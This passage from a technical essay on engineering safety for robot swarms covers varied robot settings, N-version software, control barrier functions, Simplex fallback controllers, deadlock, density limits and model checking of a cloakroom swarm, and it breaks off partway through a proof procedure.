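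If all 9 gigawatts were spread evenly over eight thresholds, each step would remove about 1.1 gigawatts, well within the reserve. Each step would also lower the frequency a little, so the rise might stop before it reached the next threshold. With a single threshold, every inverter disconnects before any of them can detect the effect of the others disconnecting.

Choosing different values at the factory would have cost almost nothing, but repairing the installations afterwards took longer than planned. *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (pv magazine, 2014) reported delays in upgrading about 90,000 medium-sized installations, because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part.

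Staggering was mainly a way to fix old equipment. According to Clean Energy Wire, European rules have required solar inverters to reduce their power gradually since 2018, and in some cases this has already helped to steady the frequency. EU rules from 2016 also allow network operators to choose randomised switch-off frequencies for the smallest generators instead of a gradual reduction. The European Commission's draft *Network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026) would replace the 2016 rules.

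The German case also shows that identical inverters don't need different thresholds if they respond gradually, because no single frequency sets off a large change. Before giving units different thresholds, designers should ask whether the units need to react abruptly at all. But identical units that respond gradually can still amplify a disturbance if they all react too strongly, as in the line of cruise-control cars.

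If the units have to react abruptly, their thresholds should vary only on the safe side of the limit. For example, forty warehouse robots might all start fully charged, use 10% of their charge an hour and have to stay at or above 20%. If they all leave for the charger at 20%, they arrive together and some may run flat in the queue. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 20% to 50%, they arrive over three hours, and none falls below the limit before setting off. Thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 35% would space out the arrivals just as well, but half of the robots would fall below the limit before setting off.

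### Giving a swarm temperaments

Robots in a swarm differ even if nobody plans it, because motors, batteries and sensors are never quite the same. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, proposes that designers shape these differences instead of trying to remove them. The idea comes from research on animals, where "temperament" means differences between individuals that persist over time and across situations. Hunt takes five axes from this research:

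- Boldness is how much known danger a robot accepts, such as the level of radiation it will enter.
- Exploration is how strongly it prefers unfamiliar places to those it has already mapped.
- Activity is how hard it works, at a cost in energy and wear.
- Aggressiveness is how readily it claims a charging station or the right of way and leaves others to yield.
- Sociability is how close it stays to other robots.

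Each robot has a setting τ (tau) between 0 and 1 on each axis that matters for the mission. The designer chooses how τ is distributed across the swarm. Manufacturing differences usually produce a bell curve around one value, but a designer might want two clusters, with most of the robots patrolling slowly and a few ready to respond in a burst. Hunt also distinguishes between how far apart the settings are and how evenly they are spread. The two clusters cover a wide range very unevenly, whereas the bell curve covers a narrower range more smoothly.

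A setting can stay fixed or shift with conditions according to a simple rule:

τ(c) = τ₀ + s × (c − c̄)

Here c is a cue such as battery charge, c̄ is its expected value, τ₀ is the robot's baseline setting and s is how strongly it reacts. (Hunt writes s as β, which is unrelated to the beta factor.) For example, a robot might have a baseline activity of 0.6, s = 0.8 and an expected charge of 50%. When its battery falls to 25%, its activity becomes 0.6 + 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4, so it slows down to save power. A robot could also revise τ₀ and s as it learns from experience.

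Hunt warns that a strong reaction to an unreliable or fast-changing cue may lag behind events or overshoot, so a fixed setting is sometimes better. If all the robots read the same cue, reacting to it can also make the swarm less safe by removing the variation between them. Suppose their boldness ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, and a reported threat lowers every setting by 0.6. Since no setting can go below 0, every robot ends up at 0, and the swarm loses its variation in unusual conditions, when the designer most wanted it. Cues that differ between robots, such as each robot's own battery level, are less likely to cause this.

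The method has three phases. In the first, the designer identifies which axes of difference matter for the mission, proposes a distribution of settings and decides whether those settings should shift. In the second, simulations refine the proposal, starting with single axes and ending with rehearsals of the whole mission. The third phase is deployment. Hunt gives the example of a nuclear site where most robots keep strictly away from high radiation while a few bold scouts tolerate more of it. The limits are control barrier functions, which are mathematical constraints that keep a robot out of forbidden states.

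An operator can understand "boldness = 0.2" much more easily than the inside of a neural network, and Hunt counts this as a major advantage. It is one for a single robot, but knowing each robot's setting isn't enough to predict what the group will do. Hunt accepts that without simulation it is hard to predict where the robots will end up.

### What mixed groups have achieved

*Temperament Engineering* contains no new experiments, so the case for it depends on earlier work. Four studies that Hunt cites are the most relevant:

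- Kengyel and colleagues (2015) studied robots that had to gather in one place. They used behaviours modelled on young honeybees, which included walking at random, following walls and staying put. An evolutionary search for the best proportions found a mixture that beat every uniform swarm. The best mixture was not an obvious one.
- York and colleagues (2024), with Hunt among them, simulated robots on patrol. Teams of mostly attentive robots with a single explorer did better than uniform teams, but only once the robots shared what they found.
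- Piro and colleagues (2026) simulated a search for the source of a smell in turbulent air. Swarms that combined explorers with robots that followed up existing clues beat swarms in which every robot balanced the two.
- Zakir and colleagues (2024) argued that a mixture of decision rules can help a swarm adapt when its surroundings change.

The clearest explanation of why variety can help comes from the smell search. Readings from nearby points in the air are similar, so robots with the same strategy are prone to the same mistake. In effect, a misleading patch of air is a shared cause, and identical decision-making is the coupling factor. The patrol result shows that explorers contribute little unless they share what they discover.

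Hunt himself calls the evidence scattered and mostly limited to one axis at a time. The evidence is also about performance, such as how quickly a swarm gathers or finds something. A swarm that finds a leak sooner may still have more collisions, and these results don't show how mixing different units affects rare accidents.

Hein and Bongard (2026) ran a more detailed experiment in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*. They simulated 100 small machines made of springs and point masses, each with a different body, and trained each to move to the right on flat ground. They then joined the machines in pairs with springy connectors, which they also trained, some on pairs of identical machines and others on mixed pairs. The connectors joined the machines either loosely or tightly. Finally, they placed the pairs in 12 new environments, including ice, sand, slopes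 and wind, without further training.

Single machines had covered almost four body lengths on flat ground but only slightly more than two in the new environments. All the pairs also did worse there, but loosely joined mixed pairs did best on average if their connectors had also been trained on mixed pairs. Connectors that had been trained only on identical machines could not take advantage of the differences between machines in mixed pairs. Larger and more diverse groups held up even better in the new environments.

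These machines were physically tied together, so the result may not carry over to free-moving robots. The training result is still a useful warning to designers who add variation late. A coordination rule developed for identical robots may work badly in a mixed swarm, and designers can learn little about the mixed swarm by testing the uniform one. Hein and Bongard also point to research in several fields in which variation without suitable coordination slowed agreement or spread errors.

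Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, conclude from a literature review that well-planned differences between units make swarms more resilient. They define a swarm's resilience as its performance after a failure divided by its normal performance, averaged over a list of failures. This ratio can be higher for a swarm that performs worse both before and after a failure. For example, a uniform swarm that scores 100 normally and 60 after a failure has a ratio of 0.6, while a mixed swarm that scores 70 and 49 has a ratio of 0.7. Comparisons should therefore give both scores as well as the ratio.

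### Different programs and different machines

If one programming error can stop a whole fleet, separate teams could write separate programs for it. The best-known test of this idea dates from 1986. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. They then ran every program on a million random test cases.

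Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the cases, and eight failed together in two of them. This was far more than chance would produce if the failures were independent. Some cases were difficult, and programmers who had never spoken to one another got the same ones wrong.

Voting among separate programs would still have greatly reduced failures in the experiment. An average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, whereas a majority vote of three programs picked at random would have been wrong about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong about once. (These figures are calculated from the published counts.) An engineer who multiplies the programs' failure rates together will therefore underestimate the number of wrong answers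 by a factor of dozens.

Students in the 1980s may not be typical of professional teams today, and supporters of the technique criticised the experiment on such grounds. But a specification that leaves something out will mislead professionals too. Two expert teams given the rule "stop when a person is close" could each write flawless code, and their units could still block the exit.

In a swarm, separate programs usually don't vote. Each robot acts on its own program, so an error in one program stops only some of the robots. An operator can get part of this benefit cheaply by staggering updates. If Amazon had first sent its software update to a tenth of a fleet, and kept the old version on the other drones until the new one had flown in the rain, the error could have brought down only that tenth. The two versions must work together in the meantime, and staggering would not reveal a fault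 that appears only when most of the fleet runs the new version.

Using different hardware also protects against faults in materials, manufacture and wear. Rausand and Lundteigen list it among the defences against shared failures, along with physical separation and simpler designs. They also note that some industries avoid it, because mixed equipment is more complex and maintenance staff may make more mistakes. A technician who must remember two ways to fit a battery could introduce a fault that neither design had. If the same technician services both kinds of drone, maintenance is still a coupling factor.

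Mixing hardware can also leave a group without spares. Joshi and colleagues give the example of small quadcopters that can inspect things closely, supported by a fixed-wing aircraft with the endurance to relay their messages. If the aircraft fails and no quadcopter can take over as relay, the group loses contact. An aircraft with a one-in-five chance of failing therefore gives the whole group at least a one-in-five chance of failing, however many quadcopters it has. A diverse group may have units that do the same job in different ways, which can back one another up, or units that do different jobs, which often can't. This is one reason why a general claim that diverse swarms are more robust means little.

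### When variation is worth the trouble

Recent theoretical work by Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2026) makes this distinction more precise by asking when a team of different agents can earn more reward than a team of identical ones. Hunt reports that in many cases a fairly simple test of how the team earns its reward is enough to answer this. The result depends on how the agents' efforts combine into a score for each task, and how the task scores combine into a result for the team.

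For example, two robots might each have one hour to divide between two tasks, with the team scored on the task that went worse. Identical robots must divide their time in the same way, so the best they can do is spend half an hour each on each task. Different robots can specialise, with one on each task.

- If a task's score is the longest time that any one robot spent on it, specialists score 1 and identical robots 0.5. Searching two rooms can be like this, when a thorough search by one robot is worth more than two hasty ones.
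- If the score is the average time per robot, both teams score 0.5 and variation makes no difference.
- If the score is the shortest time that any robot spent on it, specialists score 0 and identical robots 0.5. This applies when every robot must take part, for example in keeping a formation.

A group's safety requirements may conflict with its other requirements over how much the robots should differ. A search goes better with specialists, but a rule that every robot must keep clear of people allows no exceptions. A designer may therefore want the robots to search in different places but behave identically around people.

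Good mixtures also become harder to find as the number of possible differences grows. According to Hunt, Prorok and colleagues showed in 2017 that the more diverse a swarm's traits are, the fewer distributions of robots achieve a given target. Hunt expects the same for temperaments and suggests that designers may have to settle for nearly optimal mixtures. The number of possible mixtures grows quickly, from 1,771 ways to divide 20 robots among four types to about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 among five. Setting each of Hunt's five axes to low, medium or high already produces 243 types.

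A good mixture may not last, either. Suppose a swarm has 18 cautious robots and two bold scouts, and each scout has a 20% chance of being lost on every mission. After five missions, there is a 45% chance that both scouts are gone, while most of the cautious robots are probably still working. If so, the swarm is uniform again and no longer the one the engineers tested. Hunt points out that an operator can reassign settings that exist only in software, so a cautious robot could take over as a scout. This works only if its body can survive the job, which is a reason not to build all the cautious robots too cheaply.

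## Keeping varied units within safe limits

Robots can search in different ways and still follow the same safety rules around people if the designer separates their plans from their permitted movements. Each robot's settings shape its plans, but the same safety limit restricts every robot's movements, whatever its settings. In the cloakroom, a bold robot might head straight through the guests while a cautious one goes round the edge of the room, but both keep the same minimum distance from people.

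The other design varies the limit itself. Hunt does this at the nuclear site, where the bold scout has a higher radiation limit than the other robots. The two designs need different safety arguments, even though they may look alike on a settings screen. One argument can cover every robot that shares a common limit, but each additional limit needs its own argument.

### A margin that may shrink only so fast

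A control barrier function enforces a limit while a robot is moving. The designer chooses a margin, h(x), which depends on the state x of the robot and its surroundings. The margin is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, use the standard condition:

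rate of change of h ≥ −g × h

The number g (γ in the paper) is at least zero. The margin may grow at any rate, but it may shrink no faster than g times its current size. This maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always meets this condition therefore never crosses the limit.

Suppose that a robot must stay 2 metres away from people. The margin is the distance minus 2 metres, and the condition becomes:

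approach speed ≤ g × (distance − 2 m)

The table shows what this allows for three values of g. (The figures in this example are illustrative calculations.)

| g (per second) | Top approach speed at 5 m | At 3 m | At 2.5 m | Shortest time from 5 m to 2.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.025 m/s | 68 s |
| 0.2 | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 17 s |
| 0.5 | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 7 s |

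All three robots stop at 2 metres, so g changes how fast a robot approaches but not how close it gets. Robots in the cloakroom must also stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee. At 3 metres the margin is 1 metre, so g has to be below 0.25 per second. The robot in the last row breaks the speed rule even though it never crosses the 2-metre limit. The designer can give each robot a different g, as long as each is below 0.25 per second.

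Weak brakes can lower the maximum g for some robots. A robot that approaches as fast as the condition allows has to decelerate at g times its current speed. If it travels at 1 metre per second and can slow by only 0.15 metres per second each second when fully loaded, its g must not exceed 0.15.

This barrier restricts only movement towards the person. A robot could circle someone at 2.9 metres at any speed and still meet the condition, so the designer also needs a cap on total speed within 3 metres. A low g still helps because it slows the robot before it reaches that zone.

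People also move. If a guest walks at 1.2 metres per second towards a robot with a g of 0.2, the robot has to back away at 1 metre per second by the time they are 3 metres apart, which breaks the speed rule. The distance and speed limits therefore conflict even with only one robot in the room. The designer could resolve this by promising only that a robot will not drive to within 2 metres of a person, and leaving people free to walk up to it.

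A barrier usually works as a filter. The robot's main controller proposes a command, and the filter passes on the closest command that meets the barrier's condition. The designer can therefore use any main controller, provided that a permitted command exists.

### When one robot gets a looser limit

Hunt suggests that small, expendable robots are natural candidates for boldness, since a large one with many sensors costs more to lose. This is a good reason to risk the robot, but it does not show that the looser limit is safe for anyone else. The designer would also need to establish several things:

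- What the stricter limit was preventing. If radiation only damages the robot's electronics, the owner may accept the loss. But the limit may also have kept contaminated robots away from staff, and a looser one would bring that hazard back.
- That the scout works at the higher level. Tests at the ordinary limit say little about whether its sensors and motors will last, or whether it can still drive out if something goes wrong.
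- What a failed scout does to the others. If it loses its motors but keeps its radio, it could hold back the swarm, as the partly failed robots did on the way to the beacon.
- That only suitable robots can receive the looser limit. An operator can reassign a software setting in seconds, so a robot with ordinary electronics might inherit a scout's limit along with its job.

The last problem is fairly simple to fix by storing the limit separately from the behavioural settings and tying it to the robot's hardware. A robot's low price is not enough reason to relax limits that protect people. A robot may need to come closer than 2 metres to hand over a jacket, for example, but its speed, weight and force on contact have to justify allowing this.

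### Different bodies under the same limit

Even when all robots share the same limit, it is harder for some to meet than for others. When two robots approach each other, both affect the distance between them, so designers often make each responsible for half of the avoidance. This works if they can manoeuvre equally well, but a robot that steers like a car and cannot reverse may be unable to do its half.

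Kim and colleagues simulated up to 30 robots of five types, which started and finished at random places in an 11-metre square. When the robots in each pair shared the work of avoiding each other equally, the forward-only robots in the group of 30 had no command that satisfied all their limits in 13.5% of time steps. This fell to 6.6% when the more agile robot in each pair did more of the avoiding, within both robots' physical limits. The barrier's guarantee does not apply in those time steps, and the robots braked as hard as they could.

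In the same simulations, robots that assumed the worst about their neighbours and expected no cooperation became so cautious that they froze. In groups of 30, only about 1% of them reached their goals, compared with 90% for the shared method. The exact gap may not mean much, because the researchers ran the rival method themselves, in much denser traffic than it suits. The freezing is plausible, though, since a robot has no safe move if it assumes that all the neighbours surrounding it might rush at it.

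### A simple controller in reserve

Some controllers, particularly those that use neural networks, are too complex to verify in advance. Monitored fallback pairs such a controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. The usual form is the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides into a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller, and a decision module. The module switches to the simpler controller when the complex one's commands could become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

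The trusted controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, put all three parts into every unit. Each unit works out how much of its margin it could lose before the next check if everyone did the worst possible thing, and switches to the trusted controller if less than that remains. It switches back only when the margin is several times larger, which prevents it from flipping back and forth. For example, if two robots can close in at 2 metres per second and check ten times a second, the margin can shrink by 0.2 metres between checks. They would switch below 0.2 metres and might switch back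 above 0.6. (This illustration assumes that the margin already allows for braking.)

The proof that the whole group stays safe puts no conditions on the complex controller, so designers can vary it. But the proof assumes that all units have the same dynamics, follow the same switching rule and measure their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. A group with mixed hardware needs a new proof, and a single unit that doesn't follow the switching rule is enough to invalidate the existing proof.

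Engineers do not always need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced that proof with checks during operation. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

In a later study, *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026), Kim and colleagues gave each robot a fallback stopping manoeuvre suited to its own brakes and steering. Before a robot acts, the filter checks whether the robot and its neighbours could still stop safely afterwards. If not, the filter blends the robot's intended command with its stopping manoeuvre until the check succeeds.

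They again simulated groups of up to 30 robots, with 50 trials for each of three group sizes. With the filter, no pair came closer than the required distance in any of the 150 trials. Two variations show what the result depended on:

- A filter that assumed the same braking for every robot let pairs come too close in 28% of trials with 30 robots. The breaches averaged only 4 millimetres, but the method was supposed to prevent them entirely.
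- When each robot chose its own blend, a pair of choices that had each passed a check could fail in combination. This happened in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots and in 26 of 50 with 30. It never happened when all robots within range of one another, directly or through others, used the same blend.

The second result limits how independent varied units can be. Robots can have different goals and different brakes, but they have to coordinate how far they depart from their plans. This coordination slows them down. In the group of 30, robots near others braked fully in 8.6% of time steps, compared with 0.7% when they chose independently, and about one robot in seven failed to reach its goal within the 50 seconds allowed. Five real robots also kept the required distances in a test, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second.

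A fallback that is right for one unit can be wrong for many. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After what the paper calls a technical glitch, as many as 440 drones attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River, and the operator lost almost 350 of them. Nobody was hurt. Landing is a sensible response for a drone in trouble, but this fallback evidently took too little account of what was below. TII, which develops systems of this kind, argues that better ones could have reduced the risk.

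### Eight drones outdoors

Most of these results come from simulation. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 papers on controlling, verifying or managing swarms and found that only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% had tests with more than three drones. The three researchers flew eight drones in their own tests.

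Every half second, each drone calculates a box that contains all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, given its speed and the error in its satellite positioning. It broadcasts the box by radio, and every drone that receives it checks for overlap with its own. If the boxes overlap, the receiving drone brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. The method could suit a varied group, because a faster drone would broadcast a larger box and the same rule would apply to all. The study did not test this, because its eight drones were identical.

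To test the system, the researchers interrupted an ordinary mission and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height. They report 140 drone flights, including six with the full swarm, and say the system detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds ahead. No drones collided. The paper uses 140 for both flights and attempts, so it probably counts one attempt per drone on each flight. Even if these were 140 independent tests, a system that misses 2% of collisions would have about a 6% chance of passing all of them. The drones received the same order at the same moment, so the tests were not independent and the evidence is even weaker.

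Verification took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, including 300 to 500 for the radio. The calculation was meant to take 5 milliseconds but took up to 16 in the first phase of the experiments, because the program started another round of refinement whenever it had any time left. The researchers corrected this by predicting how long the next round would take. They had less control over radio delays. In the first phase, every message that arrived did so within a second, but in the second phase the longest delays ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 seconds, depending on the drone.

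About 40% of messages never arrived. Phillips and colleagues reason that if a drone sends five messages before a collision, the probability that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This assumes losses are independent, but interference or an obstacle may well block several messages in a row.

The formula they derive from this also seems to contain a sign error. It relates the interval between messages to the four-second forecast and the radio delay:

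interval = (forecast + delay) / 4

By the paper's own definitions, the delay should be subtracted, since a late message leaves less time to react. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, the published formula allows 1.7 seconds between messages, while the corrected one allows 0.3. The drones sent a message every 0.5 seconds, which is frequent enough for typical delays but not for the longest ones. Neither version leaves time to brake. If a drone needs two seconds to stop, a message that takes 2.8 seconds to arrive is already too late. (These are illustrative calculations.)

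The paper reports no missed collisions. It explains how false alarms arise but does not count them. The calculated box is always larger than the space the drone can reach, and shortening the calculation makes it larger still. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped after one millisecond of calculation but not after 50. Without a count of false alarms, an operator can't tell how often the swarm would stop unnecessarily, and every stop lasts until the ground station intervenes. The experiment is good evidence that drones with cheap hardware can run such checks outdoors, but weaker evidence that the checks would almost never fail or that the swarm could get much work done with them.

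The researchers calculate from the first-phase times that the onboard computers could handle a swarm of 3,968 drones. The same formula gives about 630 with the slower overlap checks of the second phase. The researchers expect the radio network to become overloaded long before a swarm reaches either size.

### When every unit is safe and nothing moves

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor. Each is trying to move forward but must keep its distance from the other. As they get closer, their filters allow less and less speed, until the permitted command closest to "forward" is "stop". Both robots have obeyed their limits, but they are now in a deadlock and will stay there indefinitely.

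Giving the robots different values of g does not break the deadlock. The bolder robot just reaches it sooner. A difference between the robots can break the deadlock only if it makes one of them give way, for instance by stepping aside or backing up.

Larger groups of robots can stall even without a corridor. In a simulation in *FORMULA* (2026), four robots whose paths crossed stalled in front of an intersection because their safety limits conflicted with the goal of staying in formation. Detecting the stall and slightly shifting the robots' target positions got them through. This method acts only after the robots are stuck, which is acceptable in a warehouse aisle but much less so in front of a fire exit.

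Priority rules can prevent the stall. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) give robots yielding preferences instead of a fixed ranking. They derive conditions on these preferences, and on the robots' ordinary controllers, that rule out deadlock. Because the robots' braking is limited, the barrier condition sometimes must be relaxed slightly, and they compensate with a larger safety margin. They have so far tested the method only in simulation.

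Hunt's "aggressiveness" setting, which determines how readily a robot claims the right of way, could serve as a simple priority rule. If two robots have the same setting, they need a tie-break, such as letting the one with the lower serial number go first. The designer should also let a robot's priority rise while it waits, or the least aggressive robots may never get through in heavy traffic.

### Limits for the whole group

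Safety margins take up floor space, which limits how many robots fit. If robots keep 10% more distance from one another, each needs 21% more floor. In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026), an arena 0.8 metres square can hold at most 137 robots that must stay 7 centimetres apart, although their bodies would cover only 30% of the floor. The study treats 100 robots as the largest swarm that still has some room to move.

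The cloakroom requirements allow at most four boxes and robots per square metre. If we assume that each must stay half a metre from the next, measured between centres, circles of that diameter would cover 79% of the floor. That is nearly as crowded as the 137 small robots, at 82%. To leave the same margin as the swarm of 100, the cap would have to be about three per square metre. The designer should therefore calculate a density cap from the distance that the units keep, and must recalculate it whenever that distance changes.

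Designers can also apply the barrier idea to a particular place, such as the exits, which a density cap for the whole room does not protect. *Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2025) limits how much of the swarm may be in a danger area. The method represents each robot's uncertain position as a smooth hump, adds the humps together and caps their total inside the area. The margin is the cap minus the current total, and the smaller it is, the more slowly the total may rise. The centralised version needs real-time contact with every robot, which the paper describes as often unrealistic for large fields or teams.

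Safety limits for whole swarms are less mature than those for single vehicles. Engineers have already implemented control barrier functions on a test jet, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes. *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (2026) notes that safety guarantees for a swarm as a whole remain relatively scarce. *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (2026), which also covers steering a swarm's density, includes an experiment with six robots.

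The cloakroom may not need such advanced mathematics. Its designer could issue two permits for the area around each exit and require a robot to hold one before entering. If the message granting a permit gets lost, the robot waits outside, so an unreliable radio delays robots rather than causing them to block the exit.

Permits alone would not remove a robot that is already in the doorway when the crowd arrives. With people on every side, it may be unable to move without breaking its distance limits, so it will stay there and block the way. Drivers face the same problem at busy junctions, where the rule in many countries is not to enter until there is space to leave on the other side. Similarly, a robot should enter the doorway only if it has a clear way out, and should never wait there. It could still break down halfway through, so someone must be able to push it aside.

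## Testing the group before it is deployed

Before guests arrive, a team can check in three ways whether its robots will keep a fire exit clear. Model checking exhaustively computes whether, or with what probability, a formal model meets a stated property. It covers every sequence of events the model allows, but nothing the model leaves out. Simulation can include more physical detail, but each run follows only one sequence of events. Trials with real robots include all the physics, but are so expensive that most teams can run only a few.

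Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 studies from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods, meaning mathematical specification and proof, to autonomous robots. Model checking was the most common method, used in 130 studies. Only 31 studies (17%) combined several formal methods, up from 13% in an earlier survey. Phillips and colleagues found outdoor trials in only 8% of the swarm papers they surveyed.

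### The cloakroom at four levels

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* reports all three kinds of test on one cloakroom swarm. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, wandered at random through an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers, the platforms that hold the jackets. They took the carriers to a deposit area along the right-hand wall. On the far side, a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres, which no robot was allowed to enter, protected a fire exit. Only one robot at a time was allowed in the amber zone, a 50-centimetre buffer around the red one.

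Every run lasted 200 seconds. The researchers worked at four levels:

- They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, where robots recognised every object perfectly and carriers vanished on delivery.
- They ran 10 trials in a detailed simulator with friction, collisions and sensor noise. It used the same code as the real robots.
- They built formal models from both sets of data and checked them with PRISM, a program that computes how probable an event is in a model.
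- They ran five trials with real robots, and cameras around the arena tracked their positions.

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at every level, but the levels disagreed about how badly:

| Level | Trials | Time with a robot in the red zone | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation, through PRISM | 1,000 | 14 s | 7% |
| Detailed simulation, through PRISM | 10 | 46 s | 23% |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 s | 37% |

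PRISM's results for the two simulations, 0.07 and 0.23, match the share of one-second steps with a robot in the red zone. They could be mistaken for the chance that a run contains a violation at some point, which is normally higher. The gap was wider still for the amber zone, which held more than one robot for 11 seconds in the detailed simulation and 44 seconds in the real trials.

The researchers had expected differences, because the simulators handled random movement, collision avoidance and positioning differently and small inaccuracies add up over a run. The figures from the real robots are also uncertain, because there were only five trials and the cameras lost track of robots for 10% to 21% of the time, once for 22.8 seconds. Even so, the level with the most trials produced the most reassuring results. Running a simulator more times makes its results more precise but does not correct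 errors in the simulator.

The red-zone result also has a simple explanation, which is that the robots were not programmed to stay out. The red zone covers 11.5% of the floor. As an illustration, if five robots were spread evenly and independently across the floor, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or 91 seconds per run. The real robots came fairly close to that, although they started on the other side of the arena. A single wandering robot would break the rule too, so this violation is hardly emergent. The researchers suggest putting a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and programming the robots to avoid it.

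The tests also revealed problems without anyone having to look for them at the exit. In the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding collisions than working, so they could in principle keep dodging one another and never finish. The researchers plan to add random time limits to prevent this. But the arena contained no guests, so the tests could not have shown thirty robots stopping for a crowd.

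### Counting robots and averaging runs

Model checking becomes difficult as the number of robots grows, because each added robot multiplies the number of possible combinations of states. In the cloakroom model, a robot is in one of six states: searching, picking up, dropping off, or avoiding a collision during one of these tasks. Five robots can therefore be in 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of states. The robots are interchangeable, like the haulers in the quarry, so the model can record only how many are in each state. This simplification, called a counting abstraction, reduces the 7,776 combinations to 252. With 48 robots, it reduces the number from about 2 × 10³⁷ to 2.9 million.

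The model then needs only the probability of each change of state. In each time step, a searching robot has probability Pₐ of having to avoid something. If it doesn't, it finds a carrier with probability Pₛ. Suppose all five robots are searching, Pₐ is 0.2 and Pₛ is 0.1. On average, one robot then starts avoiding, 0.4 robots start picking up a carrier and 3.6 go on searching.

A model that predicts averages can give a figure such as 0.4 of a robot. This is harmless when estimating how many jackets the swarm will deliver, but less so when checking a safety limit. If two robots are in the amber zone in half of the runs and none in the other half, the average is one, which the rule allows even though half of the runs break it. If one run in 1,000 has a robot in the red zone at a given moment, the average is 0.001 robots. Rounding this to zero hides the violation, while counting anything above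 zero as a violation makes it look as if every run had one.

The cloakroom researchers averaged their data over all the trials before they built the PRISM models, so PRISM's exhaustive search covered only a summary of the runs. This did little harm to the main finding, because violations were too common for averaging to hide. Once the designers have fixed the exit problem and violations are rare, the same procedure could miss them. It is safer to check each run for violations before averaging, and then report the share of runs that had one and how long the worst one lasted.

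Because the model is built from simulation data, it will not contain any kind of movement that the simulator never produces. Agreement between PRISM and the simulator is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

### Checking every order of events

A team can avoid this dependence by building the model from the robots' program. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) does this for five robots whose paths cross on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The model checker explored every order in which messages, sensor readings and movements could occur. The researchers tried six combinations of settings and also ran each one five times in a simulation of the robots' software.

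Three of the six combinations passed model checking, and all 15 of their simulations ended without a collision. The model checker found a possible collision in each of the other three, but 5 of their 15 simulations also ended without one. One of these unsafe combinations had no collision in three of its five runs. If 60% of its runs are collision-free, a team that runs it twice has a 36% chance of seeing no collision.

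In that combination, all five robots had the same speed and waited equally long before looking for another route. Trinh and colleagues think the robots moved in lockstep and kept reaching crossings together. In the three safe combinations, the robots had staggered speeds and waiting times. This fits the case for varied timing, but there are too few examples to distinguish the effect of variation from that of the particular speeds.

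The result applies to the real program only if the grid is fine enough to catch any overlap between robots, each robot stops for obstacles more than one cell away, and each robot takes longer than two sensor scans to cross a cell. With cells of 0.255 metres and ten scans a second, the last condition limits a robot's speed to 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 metres per second. Each check covers only one map with one set of starting points and goals.

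Trinh and colleagues matched the model to the program by hand and compared it with simulations, not physical robots. On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, they could check ten robots, which produced 434,615 states, but adding robots or lengthening the paths used up all the memory.

### Proofs for any number of robots

A property verified for a swarm of ten robots may not hold for eleven. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a way to prove some properties for every group size at once. Its example is the alpha algorithm, a simple rule meant to keep robots with short-range radios together. A robot that loses contact turns round, and when it regains contact, it makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on. The paper checks whether every robot would keep regaining contact, however long the swarm ran.

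The procedure has four steps:

1. Model one robot in full and replace all the others with a summary, which records whether at least one robot is in each state but not how many are.
2. Check this small model. If the property holds, it holds for any number of robots.
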